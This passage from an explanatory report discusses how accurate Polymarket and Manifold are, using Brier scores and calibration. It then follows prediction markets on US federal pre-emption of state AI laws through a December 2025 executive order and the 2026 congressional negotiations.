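No known study measures how accurate Polymarket is on small political contracts like those on the reconciliation bill. The closest evidence is a comparison of platforms in the Forecasting newsletter (2025), which discusses Brier.fyi, a site that grades prediction markets. The newsletter reports that Manifold does worse than other platforms on the same questions. Real-money markets on Polymarket or Kalshi tend to be more accurate. The newsletter still objects to Brier.fyi's D grade for Manifold, because Manifold is calibrated and has more markets than the others.

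Manifold can be calibrated and still be less accurate than Polymarket. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose two of ten bills become law. A forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster gives 0% to five bills that all fail and 40% to the other five, two of which pass. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has a better (lower) score of 0.12 because they correctly ruled out half the bills.

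A Polymarket contract on the moratorium would not necessarily have beaten Manifold's markets. The newsletter's writer compares Manifold with a "liquid" Polymarket, one with enough money at stake that traders can buy and sell without moving the price much. Several of the contracts on the bill's contents were far from liquid.

Heavily traded markets can also be badly wrong. According to the same newsletter, Polymarket gave Robert Prevost a 0.3% chance of becoming pope minutes before he did. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.99, almost the worst possible. But cardinals vote in secret and the field was wide, so a low price may have been reasonable given public information.

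### Federal pre-emption after July 2025

Markets on whether federal law would override state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% with six traders in one undated copy of the page, and at 24% with 13 traders in another, which must date from 19 November 2025 or later because it includes a ruling the creator made that day. With so few traders, one or two of them could account for the difference. The market on a moratorium before 2030 stood at 34% with only five traders.

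On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* describes this as pre-emption by lawsuit. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre permits and government procurement. The order could not overturn state laws. It gave agencies until 11 March to complete several tasks, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met the deadline, by creating the task force on 9 January.

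The order did not affect the outcome of Manifold's January 2027 market, because its creator had already decided that only a law would count. It was directly relevant to Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on the State of AI Report's prediction that Trump would issue an unconstitutional order to ban state AI legislation. That market stood at 82% some time after Trump signed the order. This is compatible with the 24% for a law, because the two markets cover different branches of government. The 82% is also a poor guide to what the courts will decide, since the market's resolution depends mainly on how the State of AI Report grades its own prediction.

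Congress had still not passed a pre-emption law by June 2026. According to the bank UBS, supporters had tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal AI bill. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected it to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly also sceptical.

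Blackburn was leading Senate talks on a package that would combine age checks and deepfake protections with limits on some state AI laws. UBS reported that negotiators had not settled how many state laws the package would block. Even a narrow version would resolve Manifold's January 2027 market to YES if it expressly overrode state AI laws and became law before the current Congress ended.
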